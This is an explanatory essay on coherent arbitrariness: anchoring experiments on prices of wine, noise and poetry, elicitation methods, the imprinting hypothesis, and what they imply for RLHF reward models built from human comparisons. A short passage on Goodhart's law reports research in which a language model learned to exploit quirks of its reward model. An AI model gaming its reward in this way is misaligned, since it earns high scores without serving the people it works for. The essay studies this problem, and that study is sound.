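# Coherent Arbitrariness: Which Parts of a Preference Stay Stable When the Question Changes, and Whether a Reward Model Can Get Them Wrong

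## How people are asked for values, and how a reward model learns from the answers

Coherent arbitrariness is a pattern in which an influence that should not matter shifts the size of the values people state, while the differences between those values stay orderly. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec named the pattern in their 2003 paper *Coherent Arbitrariness*. In one case they reported, business students whose social security numbers ended in low digits priced an ordinary bottle of wine near $9 on average, while those with high digits priced it near $28. Almost all of the students priced a better bottle higher.

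Economists commonly infer what people want from what they will pay. Developers of AI systems collect human judgments of a system's outputs, fit a model that predicts those judgments, and then train the system to earn high predicted scores. Both groups therefore need to know which parts of a person's answer would stay the same if the question changed.

### Asking for a price

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state a value or preference. When the answer is a price, it is usually either willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to get something, or willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to give something up or to endure something unpleasant. Ariely and colleagues asked for WTP when they offered students wine, chocolates and computer keyboards, and for WTA when they offered to pay students for listening to an unpleasant noise.

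Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) can differ for the same object. *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* (Berry, Fischer and Guiteras, 2012) describes a study of bednets in Uganda in which people were less willing to sell a net they had received for free than to buy one at the same price. Some of the gap may come from confusion about the procedure, since *The Role of Confidence in Truthful Revelation of Private Values* (Parkhurst and Nowell, 2014) found that WTP and WTA converged among people who felt confident.

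A buyer who thinks her answer will influence the price has a reason to name a low one. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which dates from 1964, removes that reason. The buyer states the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below her maximum, she buys at the drawn price. If it is higher, she doesn't buy. Her answer therefore affects whether she buys but not the price.

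Suppose a bottle is worth $12 to her. If she states $15, the exaggeration matters only when the drawn price falls between $12 and $15. At $14, for example, she has to buy the bottle and loses $2. If she states $9, the understatement matters only when the price falls between $9 and $12. At $10, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off. Stating $12 is therefore never worse than stating another number and sometimes better, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. For WTA, the procedure is reversed. In the noise experiments, a computer drew a payment, and a student heard the noise and received the payment only if it exceeded the student's stated price.

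Goethe tried something similar in 1797. To learn what a poem was worth to his publisher, he sealed a price in an envelope and invited a bid against it, but his lawyer told the publisher the price.

A simpler method is to offer the good at one fixed price. This yields less information, since someone who accepts at $2 might value the good at $2.01 or at $20. The two methods also do not always give the same result. In a study of 1,265 people in northern Ghana, Berry and colleagues found that more people accepted fixed-price offers for water filters than bids under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure had predicted, and they could not determine why.

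The argument for honest pricing assumes that buyers weigh uncertain outcomes as standard expected utility theory requires. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* cites a growing body of experiments in which stated WTP changes with the distribution of prices the experimenter might draw, which should not affect a buyer with a fixed value in mind. The argument also assumes that buyers have a specific value to report. Ariely and colleagues suspect that consumers often have only a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle. An incentive to be honest does not help such a buyer choose a number within that range.

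### Anchors, and who sees which question

An anchor is an irrelevant number that a person considers before stating a value. The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

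Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the number at hand and adjusting too little. The starting point can also come from people's own partial calculations. In one experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6 and so on) and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. Each group had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

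Anchors move prices as well as estimates, but only the estimates can be checked against a known answer. An experimenter can look up the number of African countries and say how far off each group was, but cannot look up what a bottle of wine is worth to a particular student. If one group names $9 and another $28, the experimenter knows that the digits influenced the answers, but not which group is closer to the true value or whether a true value exists.

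Who sees which question also affects what an experiment can show. A between-subject design compares answers from different people who each saw one version of a question, while a within-subject design compares the same person's answers to different versions. Experiments often combine the two. In one of the noise experiments, each student saw an anchor of 10 cents, an anchor of 50 cents or no anchor, and then priced noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The experiment therefore compared anchors between subjects and durations within subjects.

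Whether people see one option or several can change the result. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. Among people who saw only one candidate, the first was judged more favorably. People who saw both preferred the second, presumably because 5,000 jobs is hard to assess without another figure to compare it with. Orderly answers from one person are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because that person can see the earlier answer and make the next one fit.

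### Five features of a valuation

A stated value has several features, and some can change while others stay the same, so asking whether "the value" is stable is too coarse. For example, a shopper might pay $4 for a small jar of honey and $6 for a jar twice the size.

The level is the absolute size of each value, here $4 and $6. The sign is whether a thing is worth more or less than having nothing, and it is positive for both jars. The ordering is which jar the shopper values more, here the large one. The ratio is how many times as much the large jar is worth as the small one, which is 1.5. Sensitivity is how much the stated value changes with the amount or quality of the thing, here $2 more for twice the honey. The table shows what happens to these features if an irrelevant influence changes both prices in the same way.

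| Change to the stated prices | Small jar | Large jar | Ratio | Extra for the large jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $6 | 1.5 | $2 |
| Add $10 to each | $14 | $16 | 1.14 | $2 |
| Triple each | $12 | $18 | 1.5 | $6 |
| Subtract $5 from each | −$1 | $1 | no useful meaning | $2 |

The minus sign means that the shopper would want to be paid a dollar to take the small jar. The level changes in every row after the first. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount keeps the $2 difference but changes the ratio, while multiplying keeps the ratio but changes the difference. If the level of two unequal prices changes, their ratio and their difference cannot both stay the same. So a report that "relative values" held steady is incomplete unless it specifies whether this means ratios or differences. The order of the two prices stays the same through all these changes, though an influence on only one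 jar could change it.

### Preferences made in the answering

One explanation for unstable answers is that people often have no stored value to report and instead form a preference while answering the question. This is called a constructed preference. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed some two decades of evidence for this view and illustrated it with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the third umpire best fit the evidence.

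Much of that evidence concerns procedure invariance, the principle that two equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking of options. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer first bet then asked a higher selling price for the riskier second one.

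Slovic traces this to how each question makes people think. People choosing between bets attend mostly to the odds, while people setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little, so a large prize acts as an anchor. The gamblers' answers were constructed but still systematic, with a different pattern for each question. Some later experiments eliminated the reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

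### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs, and its scores are then used to train that system. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods that reward answers a computer can check.

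In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described an influential early version of this process. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who read a prompt and ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

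The researchers then took a language model, removed its final layer, and trained it to output a single number for any prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model connects such numbers to the labelers' choices. It is a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

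If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a labeler chooses A is one half. If A scores 1 point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. With A ahead by 1 point, the penalty is about 0.31 if the labeler chose A and about 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so choices the model gave a low probability produce larger corrections. If 88 of 100 labelers prefer A, the total penalty is smallest when A is ahead by about 2 points.

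The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 points to both leaves every probability unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. It also treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process of human feedback.

In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model becomes less like the original, because optimizing strongly for the score can produce bad responses that score well.

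This is a case of Goodhart's law. In the economist Charles Goodhart's original form, the law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Strathern's better-known wording from 1997 is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart's Law*).

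Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of labelers' comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a language model against the first. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model's scores no longer carried over to the second's. That is good evidence that the language model had begun to exploit quirks of the first reward model. But if the way labelers were asked had affected both halves alike, comparing the two reward models would not reveal it.

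Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers usually assume labelers have preferences about the responses in front of them, and that the field should check this assumption before debating how to combine the answers. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their doubts are mainly about ambiguous questions and questions of value, where a labeler may be working out a view for the first time.

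Goodhart's law presupposes a difference between a measure and the thing it measures, so it applies to a reward model only if there is something for the model to get wrong. If people make up levels on the spot, the level itself may not be such a thing. If $9 and $28 are equally good answers for the same bottle, it is hard to see how $15 could be a mistake. But the model might still get an ordering wrong. If people put the better wine above the ordinary one under every reasonable way of asking, then a model that scores the ordinary one higher is wrong about something, whatever prices people named.

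## Anchored prices with orderly comparisons: the 2003 experiments

The 2003 paper reports six experiments. The first, which used ordinary shop goods, produced the wine prices near $9 and $28. Experiments 2 and 3 used an unpleasant noise, and Experiment 6 replaced money with a trade between the noise and a foul drink. In each of these four, an arbitrary number shifted people's answers up or down, while some comparisons between the answers stayed orderly.

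### Six products and two digits

In Experiment 1, at the first meeting of a market research course at MIT's business school, 55 MBA students saw six products: a cordless trackball (a pointing device used instead of a mouse), a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. The products retailed for about $70 on average, but nobody mentioned their prices. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar figure, so that 34 became $34. For each product, the student first said whether they would buy it at that price and then stated the most they would pay.

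These answers could cost the students money. Ariely and colleagues used a random device to decide whether a sale would follow the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum, and in the second case they applied the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who obtained the original instructions and data, report in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* that Prelec had explained the pricing procedure in class beforehand, and that the experimenters carried out the decisions of only six students, drawn at random, one for each product. A student therefore had about an 11% chance that any answer would count. When Fudenberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment themselves, they found much weaker anchoring.

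In Ariely's popular account of the session, HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*, the student with the highest bid won each product. The journal article describes a random price instead, and it is more reliable on this point because Fudenberg and colleagues, who had the instructions, also describe a random price.

Depending on the product, students with digits above the median named prices 57% to 107% higher than students with digits below it. The gap was larger between the fifth of the class with the highest digits and the fifth with the lowest, each with 11 students.

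| Product | Average price, lowest fifth | Average price, highest fifth | Highest ÷ lowest | Correlation of price with digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| Keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Better wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| Chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 | 0.42 |

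Ariely and colleagues concluded that the students either had no personal values for these products or could not retrieve them. The correlations support a slightly weaker conclusion. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in prices associated with the digits, which ranges from about 10% for the book to 27% for the keyboard. Most of the variation therefore had other sources, which may have included personal taste.

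The six correlations also all come from the same 55 people and the same 55 numbers, so they are not six separate confirmations. If the students with the highest digits happened to spend more freely, the correlation would appear for every product. The later experiments matter partly because they used new people.

For the effect to count as arbitrary, the digits also have to be uninformative. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec later wrote in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) that they had reminded the students that the number was random and conveyed no information. When Ariely asked the students afterwards, they dismissed the idea that the digits had influenced their bids. But people do not always treat such numbers as meaningless. Fudenberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Chapman and Johnson that also used social security digits as anchors. In one, a third of the participants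 thought the number was informative, and in another, 57% thought the experimenter wanted it to influence them.

### Ratios and dollar gaps

Although these levels were unstable, Ariely and colleagues reported "a marked stability of relative preference", meaning that the order of products within a category stayed the same, with the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the average wine. The next table uses their published averages to show whether the ratio or the dollar gap within each pair also held steady across all five groups of students.

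| Students grouped by digits | Better wine ÷ average wine | Better wine − average wine | Keyboard ÷ trackball | Keyboard − trackball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.36 | $3.09 | 1.86 | $7.45 |
| Second fifth | 1.55 | $8.00 | 2.27 | $15.00 |
| Third fifth | 1.44 | $5.54 | 2.18 | $15.82 |
| Fourth fifth | 1.59 | $9.10 | 1.63 | $13.37 |
| Highest fifth | 1.35 | $9.64 | 2.13 | $29.46 |

Between the lowest and highest fifths, the ratio of the two wine prices barely changes, from 1.36 to 1.35, while the gap between them triples, from $3.09 to $9.64. It is as if a high anchor multiplied both prices by a bit more than three. If it had added a fixed sum to both, the gap would have stayed at about $3.

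The wine ratio rises as high as 1.59 between the lowest and highest fifths, so the close match at the two ends makes it look steadier than it is. The keyboard-to-trackball ratio varies more, from 1.63 to 2.27, and is 1.86 in the lowest fifth and 2.13 in the highest. Even so, the dollar gap between those two products varies far more than their ratio. The largest gap is four times the smallest, while the largest ratio is 1.4 times the smallest.

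With 11 students in each group, a single answer can shift these figures. If one student in the lowest fifth had priced the better wine $11 higher, the group's average for it would have risen by $1 and the wine ratio would have gone from 1.36 to 1.47. So multiplication describes the averages better than addition does, but only roughly, and the averages can't show that the ratio was constant.

In all five groups, the average price is higher for the keyboard than for the trackball and higher for the better wine than for the average wine, but the order changes between goods from different categories. The trackball and the average wine tie at $8.64 in the lowest fifth. The wine is then ahead in the second fifth, the trackball in the third and fourth, and the wine again in the highest. The design book is priced above the better wine in the lowest fifth and below it in the other four. Some of this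 must be chance in such small groups, but nothing in Experiment 1 suggests that people had a firm order for goods of different kinds.

### Why the order was easy to keep

More than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the average one. With 55 students, that means at most two exceptions for each pair. In their 2005 article, Ariely and colleagues wrote that all the students priced the better wine higher because the information that came with the bottles made it obvious which was superior.

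According to HuffPost, Prelec introduced the average wine, a 1998 Côtes du Rhône, with a score of 86 points from one wine magazine. The other bottle, a 1996 Hermitage, had 92 points from another magazine, and he described it as the finest of its line since 1990, with only 8,100 cases made. A student who had never tasted either wine, or who disliked wine, could rank them correctly from the scores alone, so one would expect near-unanimity even though tastes in wine usually differ more.

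The computer accessories may have been almost as easy to compare. In Ariely's popular account, the keyboard came with a cordless mouse. If so, the students were comparing a pointing device with a pointing device plus a keyboard. Both orderings are real patterns in the answers, but they are weak evidence that the students had preferences of their own about the products.

The second limit is that each student had only one anchor, which they wrote next to all six products. A student with 88 considered $88 for both wines, so the anchor probably affected both prices similarly. The experiment never paired a high anchor for the average wine with a low anchor for the better one, which would have been a harder test of the ordering.

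Students in the highest fifth priced the average wine at $27.91, while those in the lowest fifth priced the better wine at $11.73. If a researcher had shown only the average wine to the first group and only the better wine to the second, the average wine would have appeared to be worth more than twice as much as the better one. The better wine kept its higher price in the experiment because each student saw both bottles with the same number beside them.

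*Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) reproduces the layout of the form used in Experiment 1. For every product, the question about buying at the anchor price appeared directly above the request for a maximum price, so the students saw their number again each time they priced something. Their prices may fit together because each student kept later answers consistent with the first, or because the same number influenced each price anew. Experiment 1 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

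### Pricing a noise

Shop goods have another drawback, which Ariely and colleagues acknowledged in 2005. The students may have been unsure what the products were worth to them or what they could resell them for, and an uncertain buyer might reasonably rely on whatever number is available. An unpleasant noise avoids this problem. Nobody can resell it or remember a market price for it, and people know exactly what they will be pricing once they have heard a short sample. Experimenters can also play it many times, because earlier research had found that people neither get used to such sounds nor become much more sensitive to them.

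In Experiment 2, 132 people at MIT heard a 30-second sample of a high-pitched scream, similar to the warning signal that broadcasters use. About half were undergraduates, and most of the rest were MBA students. Two groups were then given an anchor in the form of a hypothetical question. One was asked whether they would hear the noise again for 10 cents, and the other was asked the same about 50 cents. Schilbach (2020) explains in the lecture slides *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* that the question should have made no difference to anyone with fixed preferences, because they had already heard the sound and the choice was only hypothetical.

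Everyone then priced the three durations three times, some in increasing order and others in decreasing order. After each answer, the computer asked whether the person would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more. Someone who had stated their true minimum should refuse the lower amount and accept the higher one, so anyone who answered otherwise had to reconsider. The computer then drew a payment between 5 cents and $1 from a distribution that favored low amounts. All participants could see the same distribution on the screen. Every answer was binding, unlike in Experiment 1.

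The anchor still had a large effect. Averaged over all durations, people who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents, and people who had considered 10 cents asked for 39.8. As a result, the high-anchor group heard 2.8 of the nine sounds on average and earned $1.53, while the low-anchor group heard 4.5 and earned $2.16.

The high anchor had a larger effect than the low one, however. The group with no anchor asked for 43.9 cents, which is not significantly different from the low-anchor group's price. The 50-cent anchor was close to the no-anchor price but raised prices by about 16 cents, while the 10-cent anchor was much further away and lowered them by at most 4 cents. If prices simply moved toward the anchor, the 10-cent anchor would have had the larger effect. Ariely and colleagues did not commit to any particular account of how anchors work.

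The influence of one hypothetical question did not measurably fade with experience either, even though people stated prices, saw the results and heard the noise again several times. Prices fell between the first and second rounds, but by similar amounts in all three groups. The researchers also compared the first trial with the last and estimated a trend for each person, and neither test showed the groups converging. However, nine trials in 25 minutes is a short history, and the groups may have been converging too slowly for these tests to detect.

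The answers followed duration closely, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds of noise, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds. Ariely and colleagues describe the relation as almost linear, though each extra second added about 1 cent between 10 and 30 seconds and about 0.6 cents between 30 and 60.

The researchers also divided each person's price for one duration by the same person's price for another, and these ratios did not differ significantly between the anchor groups. This is better evidence of stable ratios than the wine prices, because it uses individual answers and because people saw the anchor only once before stating nine prices. It isn't conclusive, because in Experiment 4, which replaced individual pricing with an auction, the average bid for 60 seconds was 2.8 times the bid for 10 seconds after a low anchor and 4.5 times after a high one.

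Experiment 3 addressed two remaining objections to Experiment 2. Participants might have taken the experimenter's 50 cents as a hint about how bad the noise was, perhaps as compensation for a small risk to their hearing. And with only cents at stake, they might not have thought hard. In Experiment 3, ninety MIT students priced noises ten times as long (100, 300 and 600 seconds), and the random payments were ten times as large. Each student turned three digits of their social security number into an anchor price (678 became $6.78) and considered whether they would listen to the 300-second noise for that amount.

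Students with anchors below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and students with anchors above it asked for $5.76. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. The gap between the two groups changed somewhat with duration, which would happen if the anchor multiplied prices but not if it added a fixed sum.

The 2003 paper gives the students' anchors as the first three digits of their Social Security numbers, while the 2005 article gives the last three. The difference bears on whether the anchors were random. According to the Social Security Administration's *The SSN Numbering Scheme*, the first three digits depended on geography, with the lowest numbers in the northeast and the highest in the west, so anchors made from them would have sorted students partly by where they came from. The 2005 version is almost certainly right, because the students' anchors ran as high as 997 and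 the agency does not assign 900 to 999 as first three digits. The last four digits run consecutively as the agency issues numbers, so the last three should have little to do with how much a student minds a noise.

The results are also unlikely to come from selective reporting. The research-methods blog Data Colada tested this with a p-curve, which examines the distribution of a paper's statistically significant results. Researchers who try analyses until one passes the usual 5% threshold tend to get results that barely pass, whereas a real effect tends to produce many that pass easily. Four of the five studies the blog counted in the 2003 paper passed a 1% threshold and the fifth passed 2%, a pattern that selective reporting would rarely produce.

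### A trade without money

Experiment 6 tested whether the pattern depended on money. Ariely and colleagues recruited 59 people on the Berkeley campus for $5 each. They had everyone taste a mixture of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar and listen to the same noise as before. The anchor was again a hypothetical question. They asked half the participants whether they would prefer a medium-sized drink of the mixture or one minute of the noise, and asked the other half the same question with three minutes of noise.

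The participants then saw three transparent bottles, holding 1, 2 and 4 ounces. For each bottle, they worked through a list of choices between drinking it and hearing the noise for 10, 20, 30 seconds and so on, up to eight minutes. The experimenter would pick one line at random and carry out the participant's choice. The point at which someone switched from the noise to the drink gave the longest noise they would endure to avoid that drink.

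Averaged over the three bottles, that limit was 82 seconds for people who had considered one minute and 162 seconds for people who had considered three. In both groups, people would put up with a longer noise to avoid a larger drink. The pattern from the pricing experiments reappeared with seconds in place of dollars, so it can't be due only to people's uncertainty about what a dollar is worth.

Experiment 6 also shows that an anchor can reverse a choice. Going by the averages, a person from the one-minute group would choose the drink over two minutes of noise, and a person from the three-minute group would choose the noise, even though the anchoring question should not have mattered. The orderings that held up in these experiments were hard to get wrong: a longer noise is worse than a shorter one, 4 ounces of vinegar and Gatorade are worse than 1, and a wine with 92 points is better than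 a wine with 86. When people had to compare two unlike things and neither was plainly worse, the anchor could determine which one they picked.

Anchoring did not affect every such comparison. In follow-up questions to Experiments 3 and 5, Ariely and colleagues found no sign that a money anchor changed how people judged the noise against other unpleasant experiences. In Experiment 6, by contrast, the anchor was a question about the same trade that people went on to make. The researchers concluded that people may keep their choices consistent only across a narrow range of related decisions. A student who prices the average wine at $25 because of a high social security number will almost surely price the better wine above $25. But if someone then offers to swap the better wine for a different kind of product, the $25 might have little influence on the student's answer.

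## The view that consistency is only memory of the first answer

Ariely and colleagues explained their results with a hypothesis they called imprinting. A person with no exact price in mind gives a first answer for some arbitrary reason and then keeps later answers consistent with it. If this hypothesis is right, orderly answers show only that people try not to contradict themselves.

### How a first answer could fix the rest

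The 2003 paper gives the example of a student whose social security number ends in 25. She would consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the better one. She would buy the average wine at $3 and refuse it at $40. A price of $25 falls within her range, so the range doesn't determine her answer, but she has to give one, and for whatever reason she says yes.

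That answer limits what she can say next. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the better one must be worth more, so she will accept the better wine at $25 too. When she states her maximum prices, both will be above $25, with the higher price for the better wine. If she had refused the average wine at $25, she would have named a lower price for it, and her answers would have looked just as consistent.

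Ariely and colleagues did not specify how people choose when a price falls within their range, but a simple example shows how arbitrary first answers could produce anchoring. Suppose students with a range of $5 to $30 toss a coin to decide whether to accept the anchor price, then name the middle of the range that remains. At an anchor of $25, students name $27.50 if they accept and $15 if they refuse, for an average of $21.25. At an anchor of $8, the two prices are $19 and $6.50, for an average of $12.75. If the students instead had fixed values, evenly distributed between $5 and $30, their average price would be $17.50 whatever their digits.

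Experiment 3 offers some direct support for imprinting. Some students priced the noises from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest. Their first prices were fairly close, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600 seconds. Everyone then priced the same 300-second noise. Students who had started with the short noise went up to $5.56, more than the other group had wanted for 600 seconds, while students who had started with the long noise came down to $3.65.

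Someone with a settled price for five minutes of noise would not change it because of the noise that came before. Memory of the first price may not fully explain why people do change theirs, because five minutes may also seem long after 100 seconds and short after ten minutes.

### Orderly demand from random buyers

The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people would buy less of a good on average when its price rises even if they had no preferences. This answers economists who might object that the pattern suggests people know what a good is worth to them. Suppose buyers each divide $60 at random between wine and other goods. On average they spend $30 on wine, which buys three bottles at $10 each or two at $15.

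Becker assumed that every way of dividing the money was equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof that the exact probabilities don't matter. If buyers spend a random share of their income on wine, then

average number of bottles = average share × income / price

The price is in the denominator, so the average falls as the price rises, as long as the price doesn't change how buyers pick their shares. The averages are identical to the purchases of a buyer with fixed tastes who always spends the same share on wine. In a passage that Fresh Economic Thinking quotes, Becker attributed downward-sloping demand to a principle covering "a wide class of irrational behavior as well". Experimenters later used his random buyer as a rival hypothesis to rational choice, and *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys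 six experiments that did so.

Becker's argument applies only to averages. A random buyer could easily buy one bottle when the price is $10 and three when it is $15, whereas people in the noise experiments usually asked for more money for longer noises. Imprinting is meant to explain this consistency within one person. Ariely and colleagues pointed out that someone who remembered every past choice and accepted that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C would never violate that rule, even if the earliest choices were arbitrary.

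### Three anchors in opposite orders

Experiment 5 tested whether the first anchor matters more than later ones. Forty-four MIT students heard three different but about equally unpleasant sounds. After each sound, they considered whether they would hear it again for a certain sum, then stated the least they would accept to hear it for 30 seconds. The sums rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 cents for the others.

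| Order of anchors | Price for first sound | Price for second sound | Price for third sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢, 50¢, 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 43.5¢ | 45.3¢ |
| 90¢, 50¢, 10¢ | 72.8¢ | 63.2¢ | 63.1¢ |

Students who had just considered 90 cents asked for less for the third sound than students who had just considered 10 cents (45.3 cents against 63.1), so the first anchor outweighed the latest one. The first group should have asked for more if the latest anchor had dominated, and about the same if students had treated the anchors as information about the sounds, because the order should not then have mattered.

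The first anchor did not fix prices completely. The gap between the groups fell from 39 cents to 20 by the second sound, then barely changed, even though the third pair of anchors was as far apart as the first.

The students' yes-or-no answers changed too. For the first sound, 55% said they would listen again for 10 cents and 73% for 90 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the third sound, the figures were 41% and 82%. Ariely and colleagues concluded that by then the students had formed their own price to compare offers with.

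But the students' prices may not have been consistent with those yes-or-no answers. Of those who considered 10 cents for the third sound, 41% said yes, but the group's average price was 63.1 cents. If everyone who said yes had then asked for 10 cents or less, the rest would have needed to ask for about $1 on average, which is unlikely. It seems more plausible that some students agreed to 10 cents and asked for more a moment later. That fits poorly with the idea that people reason from their first choice the way the wine buyer does.

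### Bids that converged within each group

A market might correct arbitrary prices, since people can see what others ask. In Experiment 4, 53 MIT students in groups of six to eight bid against one another to be paid for listening to the noise. Each group had first considered an anchor of either 10 cents or $1. In every round, the students wrote down their bids and the experimenter put them all on a board. The three lowest bidders heard the noise, and each was paid the fourth-lowest bid.

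Over nine rounds, bids within seven of the eight groups became more alike, but groups with different anchors did not converge. The average bid for 60 seconds of noise was 67 cents after the low anchor and $2.11 after the high one. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups.

Ariely and colleagues concluded that markets can strengthen an arbitrary influence, because traders learn from others who have seen the same anchor. The result also complicates the idea that people stick to their own first answer, since individuals moved toward their neighbors' bids while the group's overall level persisted. Every group in the experiment had a single anchor, so the experiment could not show whether first answers would survive in a market that mixed people with high and low anchors. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 53 students would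 suggest, because students who can see each other's bids do not give independent answers.

### Anchored prices weeks later

Experiments 4 and 5 each lasted about 25 minutes, too short to show that an anchor has a lasting effect on what people will pay. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, followed people for up to eight weeks. In their first study, 150 undergraduates considered buying six goods, such as a cordless mouse and a restaurant dinner, at a random price between $0 and $99, and then stated the most they would pay. Each extra dollar in the random price raised their stated maximum by about 24 cents. When the students priced the goods again four or eight weeks later, each extra dollar still added about 12 cents. Most of the decline occurred in the first week, with no significant decline after that.

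The students did not need to remember the random price for it to affect them. At the end of the experiment, 41 recalled it correctly and 105 did not, and the researchers found no significant difference in anchoring between the two groups.

A second study, with 628 people online, tested whether people were repeating a price they had already stated. Half of them stated their maximum prices right after considering the random price. The other half only said whether they would buy at the random price, and stated no maximum until a week later. The random price then had about the same effect on both halves, so the lasting effect can't depend on having stated a maximum earlier.

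Everyone in this study had still made a first choice by accepting or refusing the random price. To see whether people were trying to stay consistent with that choice, Yoon and Fong looked at those who contradicted it, for example by refusing to pay $30 and later naming $40. If a wish for consistency caused the anchoring, these people should have shown less anchoring. They showed somewhat more, although the difference could be due to chance for prices stated a week later. Yoon and Fong suspect that these people were less sure of their valuations from the start.

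Yoon and Fong's third study compared the prices stated by people who had seen a random price, or anchor, with those stated by people who had not. An anchor counted as low if three quarters of the unanchored people would pay more. Low anchors lowered stated prices by about $18 at first and still by $13 a week later. High anchors raised them by about $5 at first, but that effect was gone after a week. People who had considered a low anchor also changed their prices less over the week than people who had considered none, which suggests that the anchor had helped them settle on a price.

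Yoon and Fong interpret these results as support for imprinting, and the lasting effect of low anchors is hard to explain if an anchor changes only the answer given at the time. But their evidence counts against the most literal version of the view, in which people remember a number and deliberately match it. Considering a price seems to leave people with a valuation they later treat as their own. The imprinting account also doesn't make clear why the effects of low anchors should last when those of high anchors do not. Yoon and Fong suggest that people are more likely to see a price influenced by a high anchor as a mistake and correct it.

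### Paying for poetry, or being paid to hear it

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer persuades his friends that his chore of whitewashing a fence is a privilege, and they pay him for a turn. In a 2005 article, Ariely and colleagues tested whether an arbitrary question could likewise determine whether people saw an experience as good or bad, in this case listening to Ariely read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*.

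In the first of three studies, 146 Berkeley students learned that their professor would give a 15-minute reading. About half considered whether they would pay $2 to attend, and 3% said yes. The others considered whether they would attend if they were paid $2, and 59% said yes. All then learned that the reading would be free. Among students who had considered paying, 35% asked for an email with the time and place, compared with 8% of those who had considered being paid.

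In the second study, at MIT, 91 students first considered paying $10 for a ten-minute reading, and 73 considered accepting $10 to sit through one. Both groups then put a price on readings of one, three and six minutes. On average, students who had considered paying offered money, those who had considered being paid demanded it, and both groups named larger amounts for longer readings.

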